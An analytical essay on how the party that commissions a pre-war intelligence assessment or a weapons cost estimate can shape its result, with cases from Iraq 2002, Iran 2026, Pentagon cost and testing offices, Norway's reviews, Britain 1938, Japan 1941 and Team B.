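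US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. *Case Study: Iraq*, a chapter from the presidential commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reports that they thought Iraq could assemble a nuclear device by the end of the decade. The House voted for war by 296 to 133 on 10 October 2002, and the Senate by 77 to 23 early the next morning. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

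The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a similar view in July 2004, finding that the main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in Kerr 2004, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*). The committee could establish this because the estimate and the underlying reports were both in writing. A reader with access to the same reports could in principle have reached the same finding in October 2002.

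Few legislators even read the estimate before they voted. It was 92 pages long, and members of Congress had to go in person, without staff, to read it under guard. The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* described a later survey in which 22 senators said they had read the whole document before the vote and the offices of 38 said they had not. In a 2004 press report reposted by OODA Loop (2004), aides who guarded the classified copies said that at most six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. The counts may differ because some of the 22 wrongly remembered reading it all, or because members of the Intelligence Committee used copies that these aides did not guard.

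Reading the full estimate could have changed a senator's vote even though the estimate was wrong, because it contained qualifications and dissents. According to FactCheck.org's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, the agencies also agreed that Saddam Hussein would not give his weapons to terrorists unless he was attacked. They had low confidence in this judgment, but a senator whose main fear was terrorists with nerve gas could have taken it as a reason to vote no.

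Most people could read only the unclassified version, which the CIA released a week before the vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found striking differences between it and the classified text, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the Senate committee criticized the public version most sharply for systematic alterations. In the classified text, one passage the committee cited opened with an admission that the agencies had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

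Even an accurate estimate would have answered only part of the question before Congress, which also had to judge whether war would leave matters better. The official definition quoted by PBS limits these documents to the capabilities, vulnerabilities and probable actions of foreign nations. In Smith's terms, the agencies assessed gross capabilities. They did not compare forces or estimate the chance that an invasion or an occupation would succeed. The senators had also asked how an American attack on Iraq would affect its neighbours, and how Saddam was likely to respond to a campaign to remove him.

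The record made the authors answerable for only some of their claims. A committee can compare a statement about existing stockpiles with the evidence behind it. A probability of victory is harder to check because, as with the forecast about Kyiv, a single outcome cannot show that it was wrong. The standard remedy, which Friedman (2025) gives in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, is to take all the battles in which generals predicted a 70 per cent chance of winning and see how often they won. Few generals write down enough predictions to make this possible.

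### Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. About a week earlier, the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates, had finished an assessment of what an attack might achieve. The assessment remains classified, and the public account of it comes from anonymous officials.

AP's *Prewar US intel assessment found intervention in Iran wasn’t likely to change* (2026) reports two people's descriptions of an assessment by the US National Intelligence Council. The council judged that neither limited air strikes nor a longer, larger campaign was likely to put a new government in power, even if the attackers killed the country's leaders. It judged that no opposition coalition was strong or united enough to take over, and that the establishment would try to preserve continuity. An Israeli strike killed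 Ayatollah Khamenei at the start of the war, and in early March Iran's senior clerics chose his son to succeed him, much as the council had expected.

This assessment was closer to what a decision-maker needs than the Iraq estimate was, because it concerned the result of an American action. However, *Тревожный вывод разведки США по Ирану* (haqqin.az) and *USA:n tiedustelu* (Verkkouutiset), both relaying the Washington Post, report that it apparently did not consider a ground operation or the arming of Iranian Kurds. Haqqin.az adds that it was unclear whether the larger campaign described in the assessment matched the one that began on 28 February.

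It is also unclear how anyone used the report. The White House did not tell the Post whether President Trump had been briefed on it before he approved the attack (The Daily Beast, *Trump Ignored Grim Warnings Before Starting His War*). In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had delivered a pre-war assessment that killing Khamenei could bring a more extreme government to power (Kurdistan24, *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire*, 2026). That assessment may or may not have been the same document.

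The administration had also not settled what it was trying to achieve. Its official aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, end Iran's support for proxy forces and keep the country from getting a nuclear weapon. The defence secretary said regime change was not an aim, while Trump said he wanted it. An assessment that Iran's government would survive is a much stronger argument against an attack meant to remove that government than against one meant to destroy its navy.

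The case also gives a reason to doubt that a written record keeps authors honest. AP notes that Gabbard had dismissed the council's acting chairperson in 2025, after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's case for deporting Venezuelans. An analyst who saw that happen might reasonably fear being punished for contradicting the administration, even when correct, and put less in writing. Vague wording may not protect the analyst, though. The CIA's *Review War and Chance* summarises Friedman's finding that critics of intelligence failures blame a lack of serious engagement with uncertainty as often as they blame specific judgements.

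### How the requirement fails

Suppose the minister forbids any attack until a written assessment exists. That rule might have changed something in 1915, when the General Staff had no part in the decision. It would have changed nothing in 1961, 2002 and 2026, because a written assessment already existed each time. Britain in 1938 and Japan in 1941 also had written assessments before deciding whether to fight.

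She could forbid vague wording and require a probability for a named outcome by a named date. That would have ruled out "fair chance", but numbers can also be confusing. In 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. As Friedman recounts, one CIA official said 95 per cent, another said 60, and sceptical review teams gave estimates as low as 30 or 40. Obama complained that this left him more confused. He was still better off than Kennedy in 1961, because he knew that his advisers disagreed and roughly by how much. Kennedy had one phrase and no way to see that its readers understood it differently.

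It is harder to guarantee enough time for an assessment by rule, because decisions to attack are usually made in haste. Bissell warned in March 1961 that the CIA could not hold the brigade together beyond early April, and in 2002 the approaching vote set the agencies' deadline. A plan's sponsor benefits from such deadlines and may exaggerate them, but some are real, and a compulsory three-month study would occasionally make the minister miss the chance for an attack that would have succeeded. A rule that causes less delay is to tie each assessment to one version of the plan, so that a change of landing site requires a new assessment, even if it is only two pages long.

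The minister can make officials sign for a document that nobody reads, but their signatures prove only that they received it. Controlling the summary would help her more. Busy people read the first pages and the last line, so the assumption most likely to make the plan fail belongs there, next to the probability. The Joint Chiefs put their warning about supplies in paragraph g and their "fair chance" in paragraph q.

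## Independent estimates before major programmes

Weapons programmes and large public works give better evidence than battles on whether a compulsory independent assessment helps. A government that wants a new bomber can usually wait a few months for an assessment, because designing the aircraft will take years anyway, and anyone can later compare the bomber's actual price with the estimate. An air force that wants the bomber also has a clear interest in a low first estimate, since governments seldom cancel a project after spending billions on it.

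### The American rule

The United States requires such an assessment by law. Under 10 U.S.C. 3222, a major weapons programme may not enter development or production until the approving official has considered an independent estimate of its full life-cycle cost. The Pentagon's Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) must have made or approved that estimate.

For the bomber, the air force makes the first estimate. CAPE's director is entitled to see it, along with the studies behind it and any other records he considers necessary, including secret ones. CAPE then prepares its own estimate or checks someone else's. The estimate must include the cost of operating the bomber and training its crews, whichever budget pays, so the air force can't make the aircraft look cheap by leaving out thirty years of fuel and repairs. It must also examine alternatives that might cost less. If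 the two estimates differ, the U.S. Code's chapter *Independent Cost Estimation and Cost Analysis* allows the director to join the discussion, criticise the air force's methods and say which figure he accepts before the official decides.

An older section of the U.S. Code, *Independent cost estimates; operational manpower requirements*, covered the same two stages. It did not name an estimator, but it barred estimates by any office under the control of the military department buying the weapon. If the Secretary of Defense had delegated the decision to that department, it barred only estimates by the office directly responsible for the programme, so the army's cost analysts could estimate the price of the army's own tank for an army official to approve. The present section does not bar any office and relies on the director instead.

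Until December 2024 the rule also applied to an earlier stage, in which a department develops the technology and tries to reduce its risks. The U.S. Code then required the estimate at that stage to identify the main cost drivers and test how sensitive the total was to them. The minister should ask a similar question about her offensive, which is what input would change the verdict. Congress dropped the requirement, and under the U.S. Code's *Milestones for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, the department's own life-cycle estimate is now enough at that stage. A 2009 reform had required the director to concur in that estimate. By the time the director produces an independent estimate, the air force may have spent years on one design.

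The 2024 amendments also weakened what the approving official has to declare. Before the early stage, the official used to determine in writing that the programme met certain conditions. Now the official confirms in a written record, which goes to Congress within 15 days, that they considered a list of factors. Congress also replaced the certification before development with "factors to be considered".

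Section 3222 requires an official to consider the independent estimate before approving a programme, but not to follow it. The law also sets no threshold for approval. An official who reads an estimate of $14 billion and approves the bomber on the air force's figure of $10 billion has obeyed it. Michael Payne, nominated in 2025 to run CAPE, called the office "an advising organization, not a policy- or decision-making organization" in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne*. If the bomber does cost $14 billion, Congress can at least establish that the official had been warned.

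According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023), median cost growth was 27 per cent among programmes that entered development in the ten years before the 2009 reform, and 3 per cent among those that did so in the ten years after. This is the department's account of its own office, written for a House committee that had questioned CAPE's transparency. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of independent estimates, because the reform changed other things at the same time. Unless the department compared programmes at the same age, the later ones had also had about ten years less in which to exceed their budgets.

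A median also does not show the worst cases. In July 2024 the Pentagon announced that Sentinel, a new nuclear missile, would cost about $141 billion, 81 per cent more than the estimate at its approval in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024) cites a 2023 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in which 14 of 35 selected programmes accounted for $50 billion in projected cost increases.

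Some of CAPE's errors may come from a lack of resources. A 2018 RAND study, cited in the same note, found that CAPE lacked the staff and data to do all its cost work rigorously. In 2023 the House passed a provision to abolish the office, but the final act left it out. The act required a separate team to challenge CAPE's assumptions, but by September 2025 Congress had received no notice that the team existed. An independent office can also be biased. Defense Daily's *SASC Presses CAPE Director Nominee To Finish Required Reforms, Avoid Biases* reports that Payne admitted at his hearing that he had seen bias in the past.

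### The check on performance

A weapon can meet CAPE's cost estimate and still not work. In 1983 Congress created a second office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee tests of weapons in realistic conditions. The armed services run the tests, and the director reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective. A major programme normally needs this report before it moves from small production batches to full production. The assessment comes late in the programme, but it is based on tests of an actual weapon.

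In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The reason given in the memo, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), was that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Before the cut, the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

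By January 2026 the number of civilian posts had risen again to 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some programmes had left the list because their tests were complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them, but staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes each, or programmes in fields they didn't know. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on a faster purchasing route. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result, but a smaller office is less likely to find one.

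The office then took its public reports offline, including old ones. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes an August letter in which two members of Congress objected. An official had explained that adversaries could use AI to compile the military's weaknesses from the reports. That is a real danger, but outsiders can no longer check whether the Pentagon fixes the faults its testers find.

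### Norway's outside consultants

Both American offices belong to the department whose programmes they assess, and its secretary can cut their staff. Since 2000, Norway has instead had private consultants, under contract to the Ministry of Finance, review large state projects before parliament funds them. The reviews first applied to projects above 500 million kroner, and the threshold later rose to 1 billion for most projects. A transport ministry that wants a road can use only firms that the Ministry of Finance has already put under contract. This separates the reviewer from the ministry less than the arrangement later tested in an experiment with auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

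There are two reviews. The first, added in 2005, assesses whether the need is real and compares ways of meeting it before the cabinet chooses one. The second checks the chosen project's cost and management plan. The consultants make their own estimate, giving a range of costs with probabilities. Parliament usually sets the spending limit near the figure that the project has an 85 per cent chance of staying under. The agency that builds the road receives a lower target, which the project has an even chance of staying under, and needs permission to spend the difference.

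Samset and Volden (2013), in *Investing for Impact*, found that about 32 of the first 40 completed projects (80 per cent) had stayed within parliament's limit. Each limit was set so that the project had an estimated 85 per cent chance of staying within it, so perfect estimates would have kept 34 of the 40 within budget on average. The estimated probabilities were therefore close to right, which is harder to achieve than staying within a generous budget.

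The scheme has no control group, so nobody knows how the same projects would have fared without it. It also measures cost growth only from parliament's vote, and *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects* (Welde and Odeck, 2017) found that estimates for Norwegian roads had often risen substantially before then. A ministry can still win early support with a low estimate and correct it before the consultants review it.

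### Optimism and deliberate misstatement

The best-known evidence on cost overruns comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28 per cent. The average was 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads.

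They argued that honest mistakes could not explain this, because honest estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and planners should learn from their mistakes. Yet the estimates had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that planners were misstating costs on purpose to get projects approved. In later work, Flyvbjerg gives more weight to optimism, where planners sincerely believe their project will go well. He expects deliberate misstatement to matter more where political pressure is strong.

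Showing planners what past projects cost may lead them to correct an optimistic estimate, but not one they knowingly set too low, so someone else has to make the estimate. Cost overruns alone don't show whether an estimate was optimistic or deliberately low. Martin Wachs's *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (1990) provides more direct evidence from interviews with transport planners, who said that superiors or clients had pressed them to change their forecasts. The interviews show that this happens but not how often.

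A third explanation requires neither optimism nor lying. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that choosing projects by their estimated costs is enough to produce overruns. Suppose a government has many proposed railways, each of which will cost 100 and bring benefits of 105. The cost estimates are honest but imprecise, and equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120. The government rejects the railways estimated at 120. Of those it builds, half cost 25 per cent more than estimated and half cost what was estimated, so the average overrun is 12.5 per cent.

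Selection probably accounts for some of Flyvbjerg's overruns, which weakens his inference from the lopsided pattern to deceit. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, also attack that inference, and object that the size of an overrun depends on which figure it is measured from. An estimate made at the decision to build precedes many design changes, and measuring from the signed contract gives smaller overruns. But the earlier estimate is the relevant one for a minister deciding whether to build, because it is the one she has when she decides.

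### Reference-class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's remedy is *reference-class forecasting*, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster picks a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate by enough to give the desired chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated these increases for Britain's Department for Transport in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004).

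| Type of project | Increase for a 50 per cent chance of staying within budget | Increase for an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Railways | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

If planners estimate a railway at £1,000 million, a budget of £1,400 million has an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £1,570 million has a four-in-five chance. The forecaster doesn't have to judge the planners' honesty, because the increase allows for whatever made earlier railways cost more than estimated.

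But he has to decide what counts as similar. If most of the line runs through a tunnel, he might use the figures for bridges and tunnels instead and need only £1,230 million for an even chance. A sponsor who wants a low figure can argue for that class, and a new kind of bomber may have few comparable projects. A planner can also game the method. If he knows that the reviewer will add 40 per cent, he can submit £714 million and end up with his original £1,000 million. A contractor who learns that the budget contains an extra £400 million also has less reason to save it.

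The method was first used in practice on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the promoters had allowed about £320 million, including a reserve, while the method gave about £400 million for a four-in-five chance of staying within budget. The city eventually built one line out of parts of two, which opened in 2014 at a reported cost of £776 million. The outside estimate was closer to this figure but still far too low, although the comparison is loose because the route had changed.

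### Are independent estimates more accurate?

Studies that compare independent and sponsors' estimates of the same projects with the final cost are surprisingly hard to find. The Pentagon reports that the median gap between CAPE's estimates and those of the military departments fell from 6.9 to 2.1 per cent. The departments may have become more realistic, or CAPE may have moved towards them, so the smaller gap does not show that either set of estimates is accurate.

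Toll roads allow a better comparison, although it concerns traffic rather than cost. In *Traffic Risk in Start-Up Toll Facilities*, a study of 32 cases for the rating agency Standard & Poor's, Bain and Wilkins (2002) separated forecasts commissioned by banks from the rest. Actual traffic averaged about 82 per cent of the forecast where a bank had commissioned it and about 66 per cent elsewhere, so the banks' forecasts were still too high, but by roughly half as much. Banks have a reason to forecast cautiously, since they lose money if traffic disappoints and gain little if it exceeds the forecast. They may also have lent to better projects.

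Government budget forecasts show a similar pattern. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in forecasts by official budget agencies and its implications*, compared official forecasts in 33 countries with the outcomes. Forecasts made three years ahead overstated the budget balance by an average of 1.5 per cent of national income. Chile, where independent panels supply key assumptions, showed no such bias. Chile is only one country, but its panels are closer to CAPE's position than the banks are, because the panels have no loan to protect.

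Independence can also leave the assessor knowing less about the project. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a national missile defence like President Trump's planned Golden Dome at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome With Boost-Phase Space Interceptors At $1.2 Trillion*. The Pentagon's figure was about $175 billion within three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, replied that "They’re not estimating what we’re building", as Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Head Pushes Back on CBO Estimate* reports. His objection was fair, since the budget office had priced a notional design. But the sponsor holds the real design, and any sponsor who withholds its plans can make the same objection, which is why CAPE's legal right to see the records matters.

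### The cost of waiting

Critics say these reviews delay programmes by more than they save. *Acquisition Reform* (GAO, 2015) gives good evidence that the paperwork is heavy. It found that 24 programmes had spent over two years on average completing the information requirements for their latest milestone, and that officials considered only about half of the requirements highly valuable. The cost estimate was one of dozens of items, so the finding is a better argument for shortening the list than for dropping the estimate. Hegseth went further in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," by which he meant that soldiers without a weapon are in danger too.

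An accurate estimate saves money only if it changes a decision. Suppose the air force says a bomber will cost $10 billion, but it will really cost $14 billion and is worth $12 billion to the country. An official who learns the true figure and rejects the programme saves $2 billion. If one programme in ten is like this and the official always rejects it, a review saves $200 million on average. If a month's delay costs $50 million, a review is worthwhile as long as it delays the programme by less than four months. If only one programme in forty is like this, the limit is one month. In wartime a month's delay may cost far more than $50 million, so a review may not be worthwhile.

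A review delays the bomber only if the engineers have to wait for it. CAPE can do much of its work while they are still designing, if the air force hands over its data early. Skipping the review doesn't guarantee speed, because the programme will still have to wait if the engine isn't ready. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive fast-track programmes, but GAO found that Pentagon policy does not clearly require them to start with mature technology, according to MeriTalk.

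## How the party that commissions an assessment can shape it

CAPE's right to see the air force's records removes one way a sponsor could influence an estimate of its own programme. Norway removes another by limiting which consultants a transport ministry can hire. Sponsors usually have several other ways to influence an estimate, most of which don't require lying.

### What counts as commission bias

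Suppose that many equally competent teams could study the minister's offensive. On average they would put its chance of success at 58 per cent if the general commissioned the study, and at 48 per cent if somebody with no stake did. Commission bias is the difference, here 10 points. If *X* is the figure the assessor reports,

commission bias = E(*X* | an interested party commissions) − E(*X* | a disinterested party commissions),

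where E stands for the average over the teams that might do the work and the luck they might have.

The minister can't work out the bias from the report, because she sees only one of the two figures she would need. The bias doesn't always make a report less accurate. If the real chance is 60 per cent and staff officers tend to be too cautious, the general's figure of 58 is closer to the truth than the disinterested figure of 48. But the bias might have added the same 10 points to the estimate for a hopeless plan.

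Commission bias resembles fraud, confirmation bias and publication bias, but it differs from each. In a fraud, somebody knowingly writes something false, whereas the teams at 58 per cent may believe every sentence of their reports, and every sentence may be true. Confirmation bias is a person's tendency to favour evidence for what he already believes, and it can strongly affect an analyst who works alone and has no client. Publication bias arises when studies with some results are published more often than studies with others. A sponsor can cause it by withholding reports he dislikes, but so can an editor who has no stake in the subject and prefers surprising results.

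The *politicisation* of intelligence is closer to commission bias. The term usually means that officials bend analysts' judgements to suit a policy, but it also covers a minister who misquotes an honest report, which isn't commission bias because the assessment itself is sound. The Robb-Silberman commission found no analyst who had changed a judgement on Iraq's weapons under political pressure, though it thought the climate had discouraged scepticism. Commission bias can also come from a climate, or from the wording of a question, without anyone applying pressure.

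### Seven channels

The general can begin with the question, by asking about taking the river crossings but not about holding them.

He can then set the assumptions. The team reached its figure of 65 per cent by assuming that the enemy's ally stays out. Suppose the ally has a one-in-three chance of joining in, which would cut the attack's chance of success to 20 per cent. The overall chance of success is then two-thirds of 65 plus one-third of 20, which is 50 per cent. The team's figure is correct for the case it studied, but the minister would be wrong to compare it with her threshold of 60.

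If the general picks the assessor, he may not need to influence the work to get a favourable estimate. Suppose five competent teams would estimate 35, 42, 48, 55 and 62 per cent. Anyone who has read their earlier studies can guess which team is the most optimistic. If the general hires that team, he gets an estimate of 62 per cent, while the average of the five is 48.4.

Payment influences an assessment mostly through the prospect of future contracts, which the client never has to mention. Suppose a general commissions a study from a consultancy for a fee of 1, and the consultancy hopes for army work worth 10 over the following years. If an unfavourable report would cut its chance of getting that work from 80 to 50 per cent, the report would cost the firm 3 in expected income, three times the fee.

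A general who commissions an assessment of his own plan also controls whom the assessor can interview. He can arrange meetings with the planning staff, who believe in the offensive, and say that the quartermaster is too busy. If the assessor refuses to rely on the staff's figures, he has to estimate his own. The general can then reply that the assessor has evaluated a different plan, much as General Guetlein said that critics of Golden Dome had estimated the cost of a different system.

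A sponsor often knows the subject best and may correct real mistakes in a draft, but its comments can still bias the assessment if it points out only the mistakes that hurt its case. For example, a draft might put a plan's chance of success at 48 per cent and contain ten small errors, each worth three points. Five make the plan look worse than it is and five make it look better, so they cancel out. If the sponsor points out only the first five and the team corrects them, the estimate rises to 63 per cent. That is 15 points too high, because the five errors that favour the plan remain.

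Finally, he may decide who sees the result. He could commission all five teams and show the minister only the 62.

An assessor is independent to the extent that the sponsor can't use these channels, so it can be independent in some ways and not in others. The Pentagon's testers, for instance, kept their access to the weapons after their reports went offline. One open channel may be enough to shape the result, even if the others are closed. A scrupulous team with its own money, full access and freedom to publish would still have reported 65 per cent if the general had written its assumptions.

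### Czechoslovakia, March 1938

Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, and Czechoslovakia, which had about three million German speakers, looked like the next target. France had promised to defend it. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had to decide whether Britain should promise the same, and he asked the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what the military implications would be.

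History Commons reproduces his instructions, which described two hypothetical commitments. Britain could agree to resist Germany by force together with "France, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Roumania, Hungary, Turkey, Greece, or any of them". Or it could assure France of immediate support if a German attack obliged the French to fight.

The Soviet Union is missing from the list, although it was bound by treaty to help Czechoslovakia if France did. Poland, which had a large army on Germany's eastern border, is also missing. Hungary is included, although it wanted Czechoslovak territory. According to McMenamin's chronology of the crisis, Moscow proposed on 18 March to hold a conference with Britain and France.

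Chamberlain's list left out the Soviet Union, which settled a military question before the Chiefs had considered it. He had respectable reasons to expect little Soviet help, since Stalin was killing his own senior officers and the Red Army could reach Czechoslovakia only through Poland or Romania, neither of which wanted it there. But the Chiefs could have taken those reasons into account by giving Soviet help a low value, and he could have asked them to compare a war with that help and a war without it.

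The Chiefs replied that Britain and its possible allies could not stop Germany from overrunning Bohemia and defeating the Czech army, and that only a long war could restore Czechoslovakia afterwards.

H. C. T. Stronge, the British military attaché in Prague at the time, disputed the Chiefs' reasoning three decades later in a letter in The Spectator, *New light on Eden—and Munich*. He understood them to have assumed that Germany could attack Czechoslovakia with its full strength while defending against France. The Czechs had 35 well-equipped divisions behind fortifications, the French army had many more divisions than the German, and Germany's western defences were far from ready. Stronge doubted that Germany had enough troops for both fronts. He had read only a summary of the Chiefs' paper, and he wrote knowing how the war had gone. But in September 1938 he had already reported that the Czechs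 could hold out alone for a long time.

Some German evidence supports the same conclusion. McMenamin records that the German General Staff concluded from a June 1938 war game that the invasion would take three months. But twelve days earlier General Ludwig Beck, who headed that staff, had written to Hitler opposing the invasion, so he too had a reason to want a particular answer.

The list of allies probably didn't change the Chiefs' main finding. A Soviet army could hardly have reached Bohemia in time to save it, and the Chiefs had been gloomy about a war with Germany for years. The question they were asked probably mattered more. Chamberlain had asked about the implications of promising to defend Czechoslovakia, and the Chiefs answered mainly that they couldn't prevent its defeat. They could still believe that Britain would eventually win, and on 23 September, according to the International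 Churchill Society (2015), they expressed confidence in the ultimate outcome.

The cabinet also needed to know whether it would be better to fight in 1938 or later. General Ismay addressed this only on 20 September, in a note whose ending appears in The National Archives' *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*. He accepted that Germany would grow stronger by absorbing Czechoslovakia, but thought that Britain could reduce the German lead in the air by improving its defences, and that it would do better to fight in six to twelve months. As he predicted, both countries grew stronger. Grimwood's *Aftermath of Munich* shows that Germany seized equipment for 15 infantry divisions and enough tanks for three more armoured ones, while British aircraft production caught up with Germany's by September 1939 and radar came to cover most of the country. Historians still disagree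 about which side gained more from the delay.

The Chiefs were more open about their assumptions in a later report on a possible war in 1939. They assumed that Britain, France and Belgium would at first face Germany alone, and they described this assumption as "arbitrary" (*Extract from a Report by the Chiefs of Staff Sub-Committee*, History Commons), so ministers reading the report could see what to question.

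### Japan, 1941

Japan's leaders had more warning than Chamberlain did. In the summer of 1941, about three dozen trainees at the Total War Research Institute, a new government college, acted as a cabinet and played through a war with the United States. They came from ministries, the armed forces and private companies. The journalist Inose Naoki reconstructed the exercise in a 1983 book, partly from participants' memories. The trainees expected early victories, then a long war that Japan's economy could not sustain, then Soviet entry and defeat. In late August they presented this to the real prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, and the war minister, Tojo Hideki. By Inose's account, Tojo answered that it was only a desk exercise and that wars didn't go according to plan.

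The trainees were hardly independent, since most had government careers to return to. But nobody had ordered the exercise to get a plan approved, so nobody had much reason to shape its result, and no decision had to wait for it.

The army also had a research unit, under Lieutenant Colonel Akimaru Jiro, which compared the economies of the great powers. One of its leading members was Arisawa Hiromi, an economist whom the police had arrested in 1938 in a crackdown on the left. He was out on bail and suspended from his university post. The army plainly hadn't picked him for his loyalty, but being on bail gave him good reason not to displease it.

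Makino Kuniaki (2019), an economic historian, disputes Arisawa's postwar claim that the army burned the unit's report because it was unwelcome. Most people had believed the claim for decades. Makino found one of the missing volumes on a second-hand book site, and army publications from 1942 refer readers to the report as something the unit had already printed and distributed. Arisawa appears to have cited it in 1944. His colleague Takemura Tadao published the unit's findings on Germany in magazines, including the figures, and became more active in army circles afterwards.

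Makino also shows that the unit framed its work as a search for weak points, because its economists held that a country's economic strength in war depends on its weakest point. They reported that Britain could not support a war on the scale they assumed, but that Britain and America together could, with over $7 billion of military supplies left for other countries. They found that the two countries together had enough electricity, oil and metal, but were weak in shipping. They wrote that American aid would fail if Germany and Italy sank more than 500,000 tons of British ships a month, because Britain and America could not build much more than 6 million tons a year.

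They had reached the 6 million figure by adding the output of American and British shipyards in their best years after the First World War. Welding and prefabrication had since transformed the industry, and in 1943 the United States alone built 12.5 million tons. So the one weakness they found rested on their worst estimate. A team told to find an economy's weakest point will report one, even if the economy is very strong.

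According to Makino, a reader could take almost anything from the unit's reports. Opponents of the war could read that neither Japan nor Germany had a chance in a long one, while supporters could read that Germany might quickly finish off the Soviet Union and then defeat Britain. (Makino published the conclusion of the German volume in *Report on German Economic Capacity for War by the Akimaru Agency* (2014).) Endo Takekatsu, Akimaru's superior, recalled that the scholars had catered to the army's mood by adding that even such a thick economic wall might not be impossible to break through. If he remembered correctly, the army had no need to suppress the report because the scholars had already softened its conclusion.

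The figures that the leaders actually used came largely from the Cabinet Planning Board. Its head, Lieutenant General Suzuki Teiichi, kept the text of one of his presentations for the rest of his life. According to History News Network's *Papers that pushed for Pacific War revisited*, it was a 16-page manuscript that he had read out before Emperor Hirohito, and it lay in a locked safe for 22 years after his death. At the imperial conference of 5 November 1941, Suzuki gave this forecast for oil, in millions of kilolitres:

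| | First year of war | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available at the start, after a reserve of 1.5 | 6.90 | 2.55 | 0.15 |
| New supply | 0.85 | 2.60 | 5.30 |
| Of which from captured oilfields | 0.30 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Consumption | 5.20 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Left at the end | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

In these figures Japan never runs out of oil, but it ends the second year with only 0.15 million left above its reserve. Of that year's supply, 2.0 million was to come from oilfields that Japan had yet to capture, repair and connect to its ports by tanker. If those fields delivered 7.5 per cent less than forecast, Japan would have to start drawing on its reserve. By the third year, American submarines had cut oil deliveries to less than a quarter of the 4.5 million forecast in the table.

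The shipping forecast had the same problem. Suzuki expected Japan to lose 800,000 to a million tons of merchant ships a year and to build about 600,000. Actual losses were close to the estimate in 1942, nearly twice the estimate in 1943 and about four times the estimate in 1944. The estimate of losses came from the navy, which was in effect forecasting how well it would protect the ships.

Makino's work casts doubt on the idea that optimistic figures misled Japan into war. The pessimistic estimates were available, and he thinks anyone who knew them could see that the war was reckless. In a 2018 book, he argues that Japan's leaders chose war partly because the alternative looked just as hopeless. They expected a slow and certain decline if they gave in to the American oil embargo, but saw at least a small chance of something better in war.

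The minister's arithmetic shows how this could happen without any false belief. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, her threshold is 60 per cent only because she loses nothing by refusing. If she expected a loss of 2 from refusing, she would attack whenever 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) was greater than −2, that is, at any chance above 20 per cent. She would then go to war on an honest assessment of 25 per cent. Japan is therefore stronger evidence that assessors trim their wording to suit a commissioner than that the trimming changed the decision.

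### Team B, 1976

In the mid-1970s some critics in Washington thought the CIA was underrating the Soviet Union. They included members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens. The board proposed that outsiders write a competing estimate from the same secret evidence. William Colby, the CIA's director, declined, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

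Three outside panels were known together as Team B. Two dealt with technical subjects, air defence and missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet strategic objectives and became famous. Its members had full access to the intelligence and did not depend on the CIA for their careers. But the organisers had chosen them from experts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, as the panel acknowledged in its report.

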